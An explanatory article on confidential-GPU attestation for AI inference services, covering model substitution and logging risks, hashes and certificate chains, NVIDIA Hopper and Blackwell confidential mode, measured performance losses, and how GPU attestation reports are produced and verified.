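# Confidential-GPU attestation and public transparency logs for AI inference services

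## Why users cannot see which model and software answer them

An AI inference service runs a trained model on its operator's computers and returns the output to users over the internet. Users normally have to trust the operator about what runs on those computers. Confidential-GPU attestation replaces part of that trust with evidence. The processor and the graphics chip (GPU) that will handle a request each sign a statement, called an attestation, of the software and settings they are running. The user's device checks these statements against a public transparency log, an append-only record of approved software, before sending anything. Apple has run a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024, and other companies now combine the same parts.

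Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's draft settlement into a chat service. The operator states on its website that the model is Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and promises to keep no logs. The lawyer's browser encrypts the text before sending it to the data centre, but a server there has to decrypt it so the model can process it. After that, the lawyer sees only the answer.

### What can change unseen

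A model consists of a program and its weights, which are learned numbers. An operator may not be running the weights advertised on its website. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists substitutes an operator could use: a smaller model of the same family, such as one with 70 billion parameters instead of 405 billion; a quantized copy, whose weights take 8 bits each instead of 16; a fine-tuned variant; or another company's model. The motive would usually be to save money, though an operator under heavy load might do the same without intending to cheat.

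It is hard to know how often this happens. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints of three unofficial resellers, which sell cheap access to well-known models. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to crafted questions with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% when the researchers queried Google directly and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint match is only probabilistic evidence, and the results do not carry over to official services.

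Official services have also routed requests in ways users did not expect, by policy or by accident. OpenAI moved emotionally or legally sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a more conservative model than the one the subscriber had chosen, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Anthropic confirmed that some requests to its Claude models had gone to the wrong servers and that it had taken too long to notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Users cannot rely on the model name on the screen to detect such changes, because the operator supplies that too. In an OpenAI forum thread from August 2026, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, users complained that a smaller model was answering under the GPT-5.6 label. A respondent promised to look into it, but the thread does not establish the cause.

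Even with the right weights, answers can change because the operator also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. On 14 May 2025, someone broke xAI's rules by altering the prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok began inserting remarks about South African racial politics into answers on unrelated subjects, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reported. Anthropic made a less obvious change in April 2026, when it added a line limiting the length of replies to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader evaluation then showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line after four days, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers who called the models directly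 never received the added line.

Users cannot tell from an answer whether the service logged their request. Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes two ways a service might log user data. A new software version may add routine logging that happens to capture it, or a load balancer, which decrypts incoming traffic and distributes it among the servers, may record thousands of requests while someone is troubleshooting.

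Even an honest operator does not always control what data it keeps. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to retain consumer chats and API content that it would normally have deleted within 30 days, and this obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The order did not affect customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement, whose text OpenAI says it never stores, but those customers also had to take the company's word for this.

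### What outside tests can catch

The lawyer, or an auditor, could partly check which model is answering by asking the service questions. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's output from that of its 8-bit quantized copy, but they were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same method to tell entirely different models apart about 98% of the time. A statistical comparison of many answers did better on a large model, but only when the operator used the quantized copy for most requests. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. An operator could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. Log probabilities, the numerical scores a model assigns to each piece of text it produces, give a stronger signal, but the auditor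 needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, and many services withhold the scores.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives more ground for hope, along with the arithmetic. Suppose the operator sends a fraction ε of requests to a cheap copy, and an auditor can recognise an answer from the copy with probability q. Each question then exposes the cheat with probability εq, and the chance of missing it in m questions is about e^(−εqm). To hold that chance down to δ, the auditor needs

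m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

questions. For a small open model at 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a prompt that allowed widely varying answers gave q = 0.42. An auditor facing 10% substitution then needs about 72 questions for a 95% chance of catching it. A prompt with little room for variation gave q = 0.06, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. So the right question can expose a precision cut, if the auditor knows which question that is.

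None of this bears on logging. A server that copies every prompt to disk returns the same answers as one that does not.

### Hashes, signatures and protected memory

Attestation starts from the machine instead of the answers, and it rests on a few standard parts.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same number. SHA-256, a common choice, turns the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight into 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one bit of one weight produces an unrelated 64 characters. A measurement is a hash that a machine records of a piece of software, firmware, configuration or data as it loads it.

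A digital signature shows where a message came from, but not whether the message is true. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. If a chip signs the message "firmware hash 9f3c…", anyone with the public key can confirm that this chip's private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since.

A valid signature does not show whether the public key used to check it belongs to a real chip or to a program imitating one. A certificate chain can show this. Each certificate in the chain is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The manufacturer's root key might sign a certificate for a product line, and the product line's key might sign one for each chip. A user's device can then check millions of chips while storing only the root key.

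Measured boot produces the list of hashes for the chip to sign. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a device that starts in three stages. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader and records the result before handing over control. The bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel and starts it. A corrupt bootloader could record a false hash for the kernel, but it cannot change its own hash, which was recorded before it ran, provided the device keeps that hash out of its reach. Nothing measures the read-only code, so everyone else has to trust the manufacturer to vouch for it. Code trusted in this way is called a root of trust.

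Knowing which software started is of little use if the machine's owner can read that software's memory while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the machine's owner and from other software. For example, a TEE can store a payment key so that the operating system can request a signature but cannot read the key.

In data centres the most common form is the confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer, and one physical server can host many of them. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory and shuts out the host software that manages the server. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. An administrator who copies the server's memory while it holds the lawyer's settlement gets ciphertext. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an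 industry group, says that a system without attestation does not count as confidential computing, because nobody checks that the protection is on before handing over data.

### One exchange, step by step

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols and published the architecture as RFC 9334. The document is informational and defines a set of roles, but it doesn't prescribe a message format.

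| Role in RFC 9334 | In the lawyer's case | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server's processor and GPU | Measure the software and sign a report |
| Endorser | The chip manufacturer | Vouch for the hardware and its signing key |
| Reference Value Provider | Whoever publishes the hashes of the approved software | Supply the values to compare with |
| Verifier | A checking program or service | Judge whether the report is acceptable |
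| Relying Party | The client, meaning the lawyer's browser or app | Decide whether to send the prompt |

A typical exchange goes as follows.

1. The client picks a fresh random number, a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's hardware puts the nonce and its measurements into one message, the attestation report, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root key, checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one the client chose, and compares the measurements with the reference values, the published hashes of the approved software.
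4. If everything matches, the client encrypts the prompt and sends it. If a hash differs, the client holds the prompt back.

If the operator has swapped in the 70-billion-parameter model, the lawyer's laptop can detect the swap only if the server measures the model's weights. The hash in the report then does not match, and the laptop does not send the settlement. If the server measures only its operating system, the report still matches and the laptop sends the settlement to the substituted model. Likewise, the laptop can detect a changed system prompt only if the server measures the prompt.

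The nonce prevents an operator from saving a report, changing the software, and then presenting the old report. However, it shows only that the signature is recent. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the measurements may be much older, often taken when the machine started, and the machine's state can change just after it signs. The client must also encrypt the prompt to a key that belongs to the machine it has checked. Otherwise, the operator could show a report from one server and decrypt the prompt on another.

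A client that relies on somebody else's verifier has to trust that party as well. This applies in what RFC 9334 calls the background-check model, where the client forwards the report to a verifier and waits for a verdict. It also applies in the passport model, where the server obtains a signed verdict beforehand and shows it to each client. The architecture also allows the client to check the report itself, but the client then needs its own up-to-date set of root keys and reference values.

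### Secrecy, program identity and good behaviour

Three questions about the lawyer's request are easy to confuse: whether the text is secret, which program and weights processed it, and whether that program behaved well.

Attestation bears most directly on program identity, for as much of the program as the machine measures. To keep the user's text secret, the hardware must also keep outsiders from reading the memory, and a report can show that a genuine chip has this protection switched on. The program inside must not send the text out either. A matching hash helps with this only if somebody has examined the software behind it and found no logging, because a program whose published code writes every prompt to disk will still pass attestation.

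Attestation does not show that the software or the model behaves well. The Confidential Computing Consortium cautions that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the software inside the TEE. Measurements mostly describe the state at launch, so they do not change if an attacker breaks into the program later, although clients can refuse the vulnerable version by its hash once someone has found the flaw. A model that invents a precedent for the lawyer will do so just as readily inside a TEE. The word "attestation" can mislead because people who work on AI governance use it more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for example, applies it to assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, which a signed hash does not provide.

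After the Grok incident, xAI began publishing its system prompts on GitHub. Anyone can now read and criticise them, but publication alone does not prove that the servers use the same text. Attestation could prove this if the servers measured their prompts. Readers would still have to judge whether the prompts were good.

### From the H100 to Apple's move onto NVIDIA hardware

Attestation was used before AI services adopted it. In its 2024 announcement, Apple mentioned Intel's SGX and Amazon's Nitro as earlier mechanisms. But the processor's protection does not by itself extend to a GPU, and most of the computation for large models happens on GPUs. In March 2022, NVIDIA announced the H100, its first GPU with built-in confidential computing. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation of chips, and the later Blackwell generation also has the feature.

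In 2024, Apple built Private Cloud Compute on servers with its own chips. It promised to publish the software image of every production release and list the image's measurements in a transparency log. Users' devices would send data only to servers that attested to running software listed in the log.

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it was expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centres, into Google Cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models, not H100s. Apple and Google built the serving platform together, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Apple still uses its own servers, but for requests that go to Google's data centres, the evidence now comes from chips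 that Apple did not design. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period, so some of what it described in June was not yet in place.

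## How an NVIDIA GPU isolates a computation, and what that costs

A confidential virtual machine protects the lawyer's settlement in the processor's memory, but the model runs on a GPU, a separate device with its own memory. The processor and GPU exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for add-on cards, and the server's owner can attach equipment there that records all the traffic. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts this traffic and blocks the rest of the server from accessing the GPU's memory. Inside the GPU, the model works on unencrypted data at nearly full speed, so most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands in and out.

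### One prompt's path to the GPU and back

The virtual machine and the GPU first need shared keys. When the virtual machine starts, it loads NVIDIA's driver, the program that controls the GPU. The driver opens a session with a small control processor on the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol for securing communication with devices. The two then run a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each sends the other a number computed from a private secret and combines the number it receives with its own secret. Both arrive at the same result, which someone who records both numbers cannot feasibly compute. A key exchange alone does not prove that a real GPU is at the other end, so the virtual machine also checks the GPU's certificate and attestation report before giving it any work.

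In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced this process on an H100 by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver. The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Each of the eight engines has four keys, one pair for ordinary programs and one for the operating system, with separate keys in each pair for incoming and outgoing data. The other 12 keys protect commands, error reports, some smaller transfers and the clearing of memory.

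The lawyer's prompt then travels as follows.

1. Inside the virtual machine, the serving program decrypts the request and converts the text into tokens, the numbered fragments of words that a model reads.
2. The driver encrypts the tokens with a cipher called AES-GCM and writes the result to a staging buffer, a region of memory that the host and the GPU can both read. NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer.
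3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks it, and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory.
4. The GPU runs the model on the unencrypted tokens and weights and produces the next token of the answer.
5. The GPU encrypts that token and places it in the staging buffer, and the driver decrypts it inside the virtual machine.

The last two steps repeat until the answer is complete, and the serving program then encrypts the answer for the lawyer's browser. Data must pass through the staging buffer because the processor does not let any device read a confidential virtual machine's private memory (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). The host can read the buffer, but its contents are encrypted. The driver also encrypts its commands to the GPU, since these could reveal something about the user's data.

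AES-GCM encrypts a message and attaches a tag, a short number computed from the ciphertext and the key. The GPU recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ, so the host cannot alter a prompt unnoticed. Each message uses a new 96-bit counter value, so the same text looks different each time the driver encrypts it. Sender and receiver keep their own counts. If the host records a message and resends it, the check fails because the GPU's counter has advanced.

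A counter value must never repeat under the same key, so the two sides have to replace a key before its values run out. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that NVIDIA's software does this automatically. But according to release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025), the software could not yet replace keys on Blackwell chips or in the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs. In that mode, an application crashes when it runs out of counter values, and operators have to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

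### Confidential mode

The host switches on confidential mode, even though the mode exists to keep the host out. An administrator sends a command over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard used for remote maintenance. The setting takes effect only after the GPU resets. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory until its firmware has cleared the memory and registers, so nobody can read what an earlier user left behind. The firmware then sets up a firewall against the host. A dishonest host could leave the mode off, but the virtual machine could detect this from the attestation report.

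The firewall blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells through which software configures a chip. According to Nertney, the management controller can read only basic information about the card's health, and the debugging port and performance counters are disabled. The counters are disabled because a record of how busy each part of the chip was could hint at what it was computing. A separate developer setting keeps the encryption but re-enables the counters. NVIDIA notes that a GPU in this setting fails attestation.

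Gu and colleagues read an H100's entire 16-megabyte register space in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, to see how much the firewall hides. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 were non-zero. They could not tell whether those 1,042 are harmless, because NVIDIA does not document them.

The GPU also restricts the programs it runs. Gu and colleagues found that once a compute engine has accessed protected memory, the hardware stops it from accessing anything outside that region. Data can leave only through engines that encrypt it. When the driver shuts down, it destroys the session keys, and a new session cannot start until another reset has wiped the GPU. Operators therefore run a background program that keeps the driver loaded between jobs.

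These protections only work if the virtual machine is also protected from the host, because it holds the prompt before encryption, the answer after decryption, and the session keys. A host that could read the virtual machine's memory could read the settlement directly, or copy the keys and decrypt the PCIe traffic. The driver inside the virtual machine also has the privileges needed to configure the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode therefore requires a processor that can run confidential virtual machines, such as one with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and any break in the processor's protection exposes the GPU's work too.

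### What Hopper and Blackwell leave in plain form

The H100's main memory, called HBM, sits in the same package as the GPU chip. Nertney says the H100 does not encrypt this memory. NVIDIA considers it safe from common physical attack tools such as interposers, which are devices inserted into a connection to record the traffic. NVIDIA does not claim to prevent more sophisticated physical attacks.

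Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connection. In 2023, Nertney described encrypted transfers between Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA later released an eight-GPU mode for Hopper, called Protected PCIe, that drops this encryption to improve performance. It assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine, so no other customer's software can reach the links. However, someone who tapped a link could read the data unencrypted.

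Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic, but the software arrived later than the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported only one B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, per confidential virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that they had eight-GPU B200 systems working with full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends the protected area across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

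Sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory in confidential-computing mode. Asad and Grunseid write in the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their later list of what the mode encrypts includes PCIe transfers, commands and NVLink traffic, and not memory. Verma and Drean report in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026) that data in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is not encrypted.

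NVIDIA's documents also suggest this but don't confirm it. The August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, whose memory is external to the GPU. The B200 entry doesn't mention it. Nertney and Mandakolathur do refer to keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but Nertney used the same wording in the 2023 paper that describes the H100's HBM as unencrypted. The B200 and the later B300 most likely leave HBM unencrypted too.

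| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe link to the processor | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plain in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |
| Memory on the GPU package | Plain | Probably plain, but NVIDIA's statements are unclear |
| GPU compute cores | Plain | Plain |

### Why transfers cost more than computation

Encryption slows bulk transfers. Asad and Grunseid measured about 52 gigabytes per second from the processor to a B200 GPU in ordinary mode and around 10 in confidential mode, or less in some tests. The processor does its share of the encryption in software, and NVIDIA's driver uses only about one processor core per GPU for it, so adding threads does not help. At these rates, loading the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 14 seconds instead of 3. This delay matters little to a service that loads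 its model once and runs it for weeks. Prompts and answers are small, at a few kilobytes per token.

While the model is generating text, commands matter more than data. The processor directs the GPU by launching kernels, which are small GPU programs that each do one piece of the calculation. A launch on a single B200 took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, so each launch costs about 12 microseconds extra. If producing one token takes n launches and T microseconds in ordinary mode, then

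relative slowdown ≈ 12n / T.

Asad and Grunseid checked this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on one B200 serving eight requests at once. Each step needed about 185 launches, so the predicted extra time was 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and the server produced a third fewer tokens per second. With more requests at once, the GPU has more to compute in each step, but the number of launches stays about the same. If T rose to 15 milliseconds, the same 185 launches would slow the step by about 15%.

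Software can avoid much of this slowdown by using CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of launches and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without graphs and 1.04 times as long with them.

Copying output back from the GPU causes a different delay. Normally, a server starts copying each new token to the CPU and prepares the next step while the copy runs. In confidential mode, the copy has to go through the staging buffer, and the scheduler can get stuck waiting for it while the GPU sits idle. Patches for SGLang, a widely used serving program, move this wait to a separate thread so that scheduling can continue.

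The staging buffer may eventually disappear. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a newer standard, TDISP, that lets a processor give a trusted GPU direct access to a virtual machine's private memory, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Both the processor and the GPU must support it. Asad and Grunseid reported in 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

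### Measured slowdowns

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that confidential mode on an H100 reduced the throughput of Meta's Llama 2 models, measured in tokens per second, by 4–8%. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a server that kept swapping three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in and out of one H100. Each swap sent 16 to 27 gigabytes across the encrypted link, and each answer was only 50 tokens long. Throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31–41%. With a 40-second deadline, the server finished 50% of its requests in time with confidential mode on and 70% with it off. An operator serving many rarely used models from a few GPUs would face this kind of loss.

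For Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. The company tested Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Across fourteen settings, the losses ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged about 4%, and only two settings reached 98%.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared confidential and ordinary runs on the same B200 server. In confidential mode, unpatched SGLang lost 34–39% of its throughput running the small model Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Patched SGLang lost under 1% on average-length requests, but that test used Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that would probably have lost less even without the patches. The patches also cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, matching ordinary mode, which is better evidence that they work.

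Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. They tested Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on eight B300s with an unpatched version of vLLM, another serving program. A single request with a short prompt ran at about half its normal speed. With 32 requests and long prompts, the server kept 70% of its throughput. For a smaller model on one B300, they found that a serving program adapted to confidential mode could cut the added delay per token to about 1%.

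| Study | GPUs | Model and software | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 | Various batch sizes | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three 7–8B models, swapped in and out | Batches tuned to each model | 31–41% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unpatched SGLang | 16–64 | 34–39% |
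| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 32 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, unpatched vLLM | 1–32 | 48–30% |

Each baseline is the same workload with confidential mode off. Asad and Grunseid, and Verma and Drean, also turned off Intel TDX for their baselines, so their figures include the overhead of protecting the CPU's memory.

The Blackwell results are more consistent than they appear in the table. Patched software loses a few percent of its performance and unpatched software loses a third or more, and all three companies attribute much of the difference to the same launches and waits. All three also have a commercial interest in confidential computing, so independent measurements on Blackwell would be useful.

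Even with patched software, throughput falls more when answers are short. In one series of tests on eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers but only 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. While processing a prompt, the GPUs exchange large intermediate results and have to wait for them. A longer answer spreads that delay over more tokens. At the main test setting, using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange. The server still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

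Asad and Grunseid attribute this remaining loss to NVLink encryption, but a comparison by Verma and Drean casts doubt on part of that explanation. Confidential mode added 10–15 microseconds to each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs, and 9–13 microseconds between Hopper GPUs, which do not encrypt NVLink. Most of the delay on small exchanges therefore seems to have another cause, which Verma and Drean suspect is fixed setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

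Isolation slows training more than it slows well-tuned inference. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–13% loss on eight B200s at 16-bit precision. Verma and Drean measured a 21% loss of throughput when they trained all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, and 30% with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less computation per step but almost as much coordination between processor and GPUs, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step.

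## How a GPU's attestation report is made and checked

The encrypted link to the GPU protects the lawyer's settlement only if the device at the other end is a genuine GPU in confidential mode. The GPU's attestation report is the evidence that it is. The GPU signs the report with a key that traces back to the factory, and a verifier compares the report's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

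### From the factory to a running GPU

During manufacture, NVIDIA gives each GPU its own private key, the device identity key, by permanently setting fuses on the chip. NVIDIA also signs a certificate for the matching public key to identify the chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor inside the GPU can read the private key, so the driver and the server's owner cannot copy it.

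When the GPU starts, it checks its firmware in stages, a process called secure boot. Each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage and runs it only if the signature is valid. On an H100, the process begins with read-only code in a small processor on the GPU. Some boards also have a separate Microchip security chip that checks the same firmware. The driver then supplies firmware for the GPU's control processor, which negotiates the session keys. The GPU checks the first piece of this firmware before running it, and that piece loads and checks the rest.

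Secure boot blocks firmware that NVIDIA never signed, but a host might still install an old signed version with a known flaw. Measured boot makes such a version visible because the GPU hashes its firmware and security settings and puts the hashes in the attestation report.

The GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from a secret in its fuses and some of the firmware measurements, and uses it to sign reports. If that firmware changes, so does the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the verifier checks that the firmware identified in this certificate matches the report.

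Outsiders cannot confirm every step because the firmware is closed. NVIDIA's accounts differ on which internal processor handles attestation. Gu and colleagues note that both processors are in the trusted part of the chip, so which one handles it does not affect security.

### What the GPU signs

An H100's report contains the nonce, 64 measurement records and a block of plain information that identifies the driver version and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card). Each record holds the hash of one component or group of settings. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, sorted the measurements into groups.

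| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Settings from the factory | Fuses that control debugging and block withdrawn firmware |
| Firmware stored on the card | The VBIOS and its start-up tables |
| Firmware that the driver loads | Code for the GPU's security processors |
| Start-up settings | The PCIe firewall and the state of the debugging interfaces |
| Running state | Production or development policy, and isolation between tenants |
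| Changing state | Settings that drivers or other software make later |

The report also records whether the GPU is in ordinary, confidential or developer mode. Software in the virtual machine can request a report at any time, and reports may differ over time because some measurements can change after start-up.

### The check, step by step

1. The verifier picks a nonce and sends it to the GPU through the driver.
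2. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it with the attestation key.
3. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and its device identity key. The driver supplies three more: one for the NVIDIA authority that signed the GPU's identity certificate, one for the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier discards the root certificate it received and uses its own copy, because a dishonest driver could supply a false one.
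4. The verifier asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the certificates are still good.
5. It checks the signature on the report with the public attestation key, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and compares the measurements with them.

In the H100 process that Gu and colleagues traced, the verifier checked the certificates before requesting the report. The order of those steps does not affect the result.

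Revocation matters more for GPUs than for websites because GPU certificates can last much longer. Website certificates expire within about a year, while the sample results in Intel's *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority* (2026) show a GPU certificate that expires in the year 9999. If NVIDIA learned that somebody had extracted such a GPU's key, it would have to revoke the certificate. The host carries the network traffic and could replay an old response listing the certificate as good. To detect this, the verifier can include a second nonce in its query to the revocation service. This nonce is optional, and the example command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* omits it. A careful client therefore checks the field in NVIDIA's results that shows whether the nonce matched.

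NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for each driver version and one for each VBIOS version. Each file has its own certificate chain, which the verifier checks in the same way. The two files for a GPU together list the allowed values, and no record may be covered by both.

Comparing hashes alone would not catch a host that installed an old, flawed version of the firmware, because that version's hashes still match the file NVIDIA published for it. NVIDIA can, however, revoke the certificate used to sign that file. Users must then switch to a version NVIDIA has not revoked, according to its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python tools.

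After a successful check, software in the virtual machine sets the GPU to a "ready" state, and programs can start using it. The trace by Gu and colleagues suggests that the driver and the GPU agree on their keys during start-up, and that the user decides whether to set the ready state after seeing the result of the check. The virtual machine's software therefore has to enforce the check, because the GPU will not prevent the software from skipping it. Asad and Grunseid instead describe the GPU as withholding its session keys until the attestation chain validates.

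### A report with one failing measurement

The table shows a simplified check of a Blackwell GPU. The nonce and version numbers come from Intel's samples, while the record numbers and hashes are illustrative.

| Item | In the report | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | dfd2…5949 | dfd2…5949 | Match |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | A valid reference file | Found |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | A valid reference file | Found |
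| Record 1: fuses | 5c0e… | 5c0e… | Match |
| Record 2: VBIOS firmware | a41c… | 7be2… | **Mismatch** |
| Record 3: driver-loaded firmware | e833… | e833… | Match |
| Signature | Made with this GPU's attestation key | Valid certificate chain | Valid |

The signature is valid because a genuine GPU produced the report. But one hash is not on NVIDIA's list, so the whole check fails and the lawyer's prompt should not go to this GPU.

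A mismatched hash does not show what changed or why. The general edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists wrong settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes. It tells users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If the mismatch remains, they should stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner, though reporting it is little help if they suspect the owner.

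In one of Intel's samples, a GPU fails the comparison although its secure boot is on, its debugging is off and its signature is valid. Two other fields show that the versions in the reference files did not match those on the GPU, so the verifier may simply have used the wrong files. A client should still refuse the GPU, because there is no evidence that its firmware is acceptable.

The first version of NVIDIA's result format listed each mismatched record with its measured and expected values. For version 3, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists only an overall success-or-failure field for the measurements, so someone investigating a mismatch may have to go back to the attestation report.

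### Who computes the verdict

NVIDIA offers an open-source verifier that runs inside the virtual machine and a remote cloud service called NRAS. The local verifier makes the comparison on the server, which then sends the lawyer's laptop a verdict that NVIDIA has not signed. The lawyer can rely on that verdict only if the CPU's attestation report shows that the virtual machine is running an unmodified verifier.

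With the remote service, the server sends the GPU's report to NVIDIA, which does the comparison and returns a signed verdict. The laptop can check the signature with a public key that NVIDIA publishes. An operator who tampered with the verifier in the virtual machine could not forge this verdict.

The title of NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows that the company prefers the remote service. The service protects against a modified local verifier, but a fault or a dishonest employee at the service could produce a false verdict with a valid signature. NVIDIA says the service runs in its own attested enclave, which would limit what an employee could do. The laptop has evidence of this only if it can also check that enclave's attestation.

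| Where the check runs | Who computes the GPU verdict | Who signs it | What the client must trust about the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | NVIDIA's open-source verifier | Nobody outside the server | The verifier in the virtual machine |
| NVIDIA's remote service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's service |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA, while Intel checks the CPU | NVIDIA, then Intel around both results | Both companies' services |
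| Client | The client's own software | No signature needed | The client's copy of the verifier |

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, normally forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's signed verdict in a larger signed result. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel returns no result. Intel can also run a GPU verifier itself, which avoids relying on NVIDIA's verification service but still requires NVIDIA's reference values and revocation responses.

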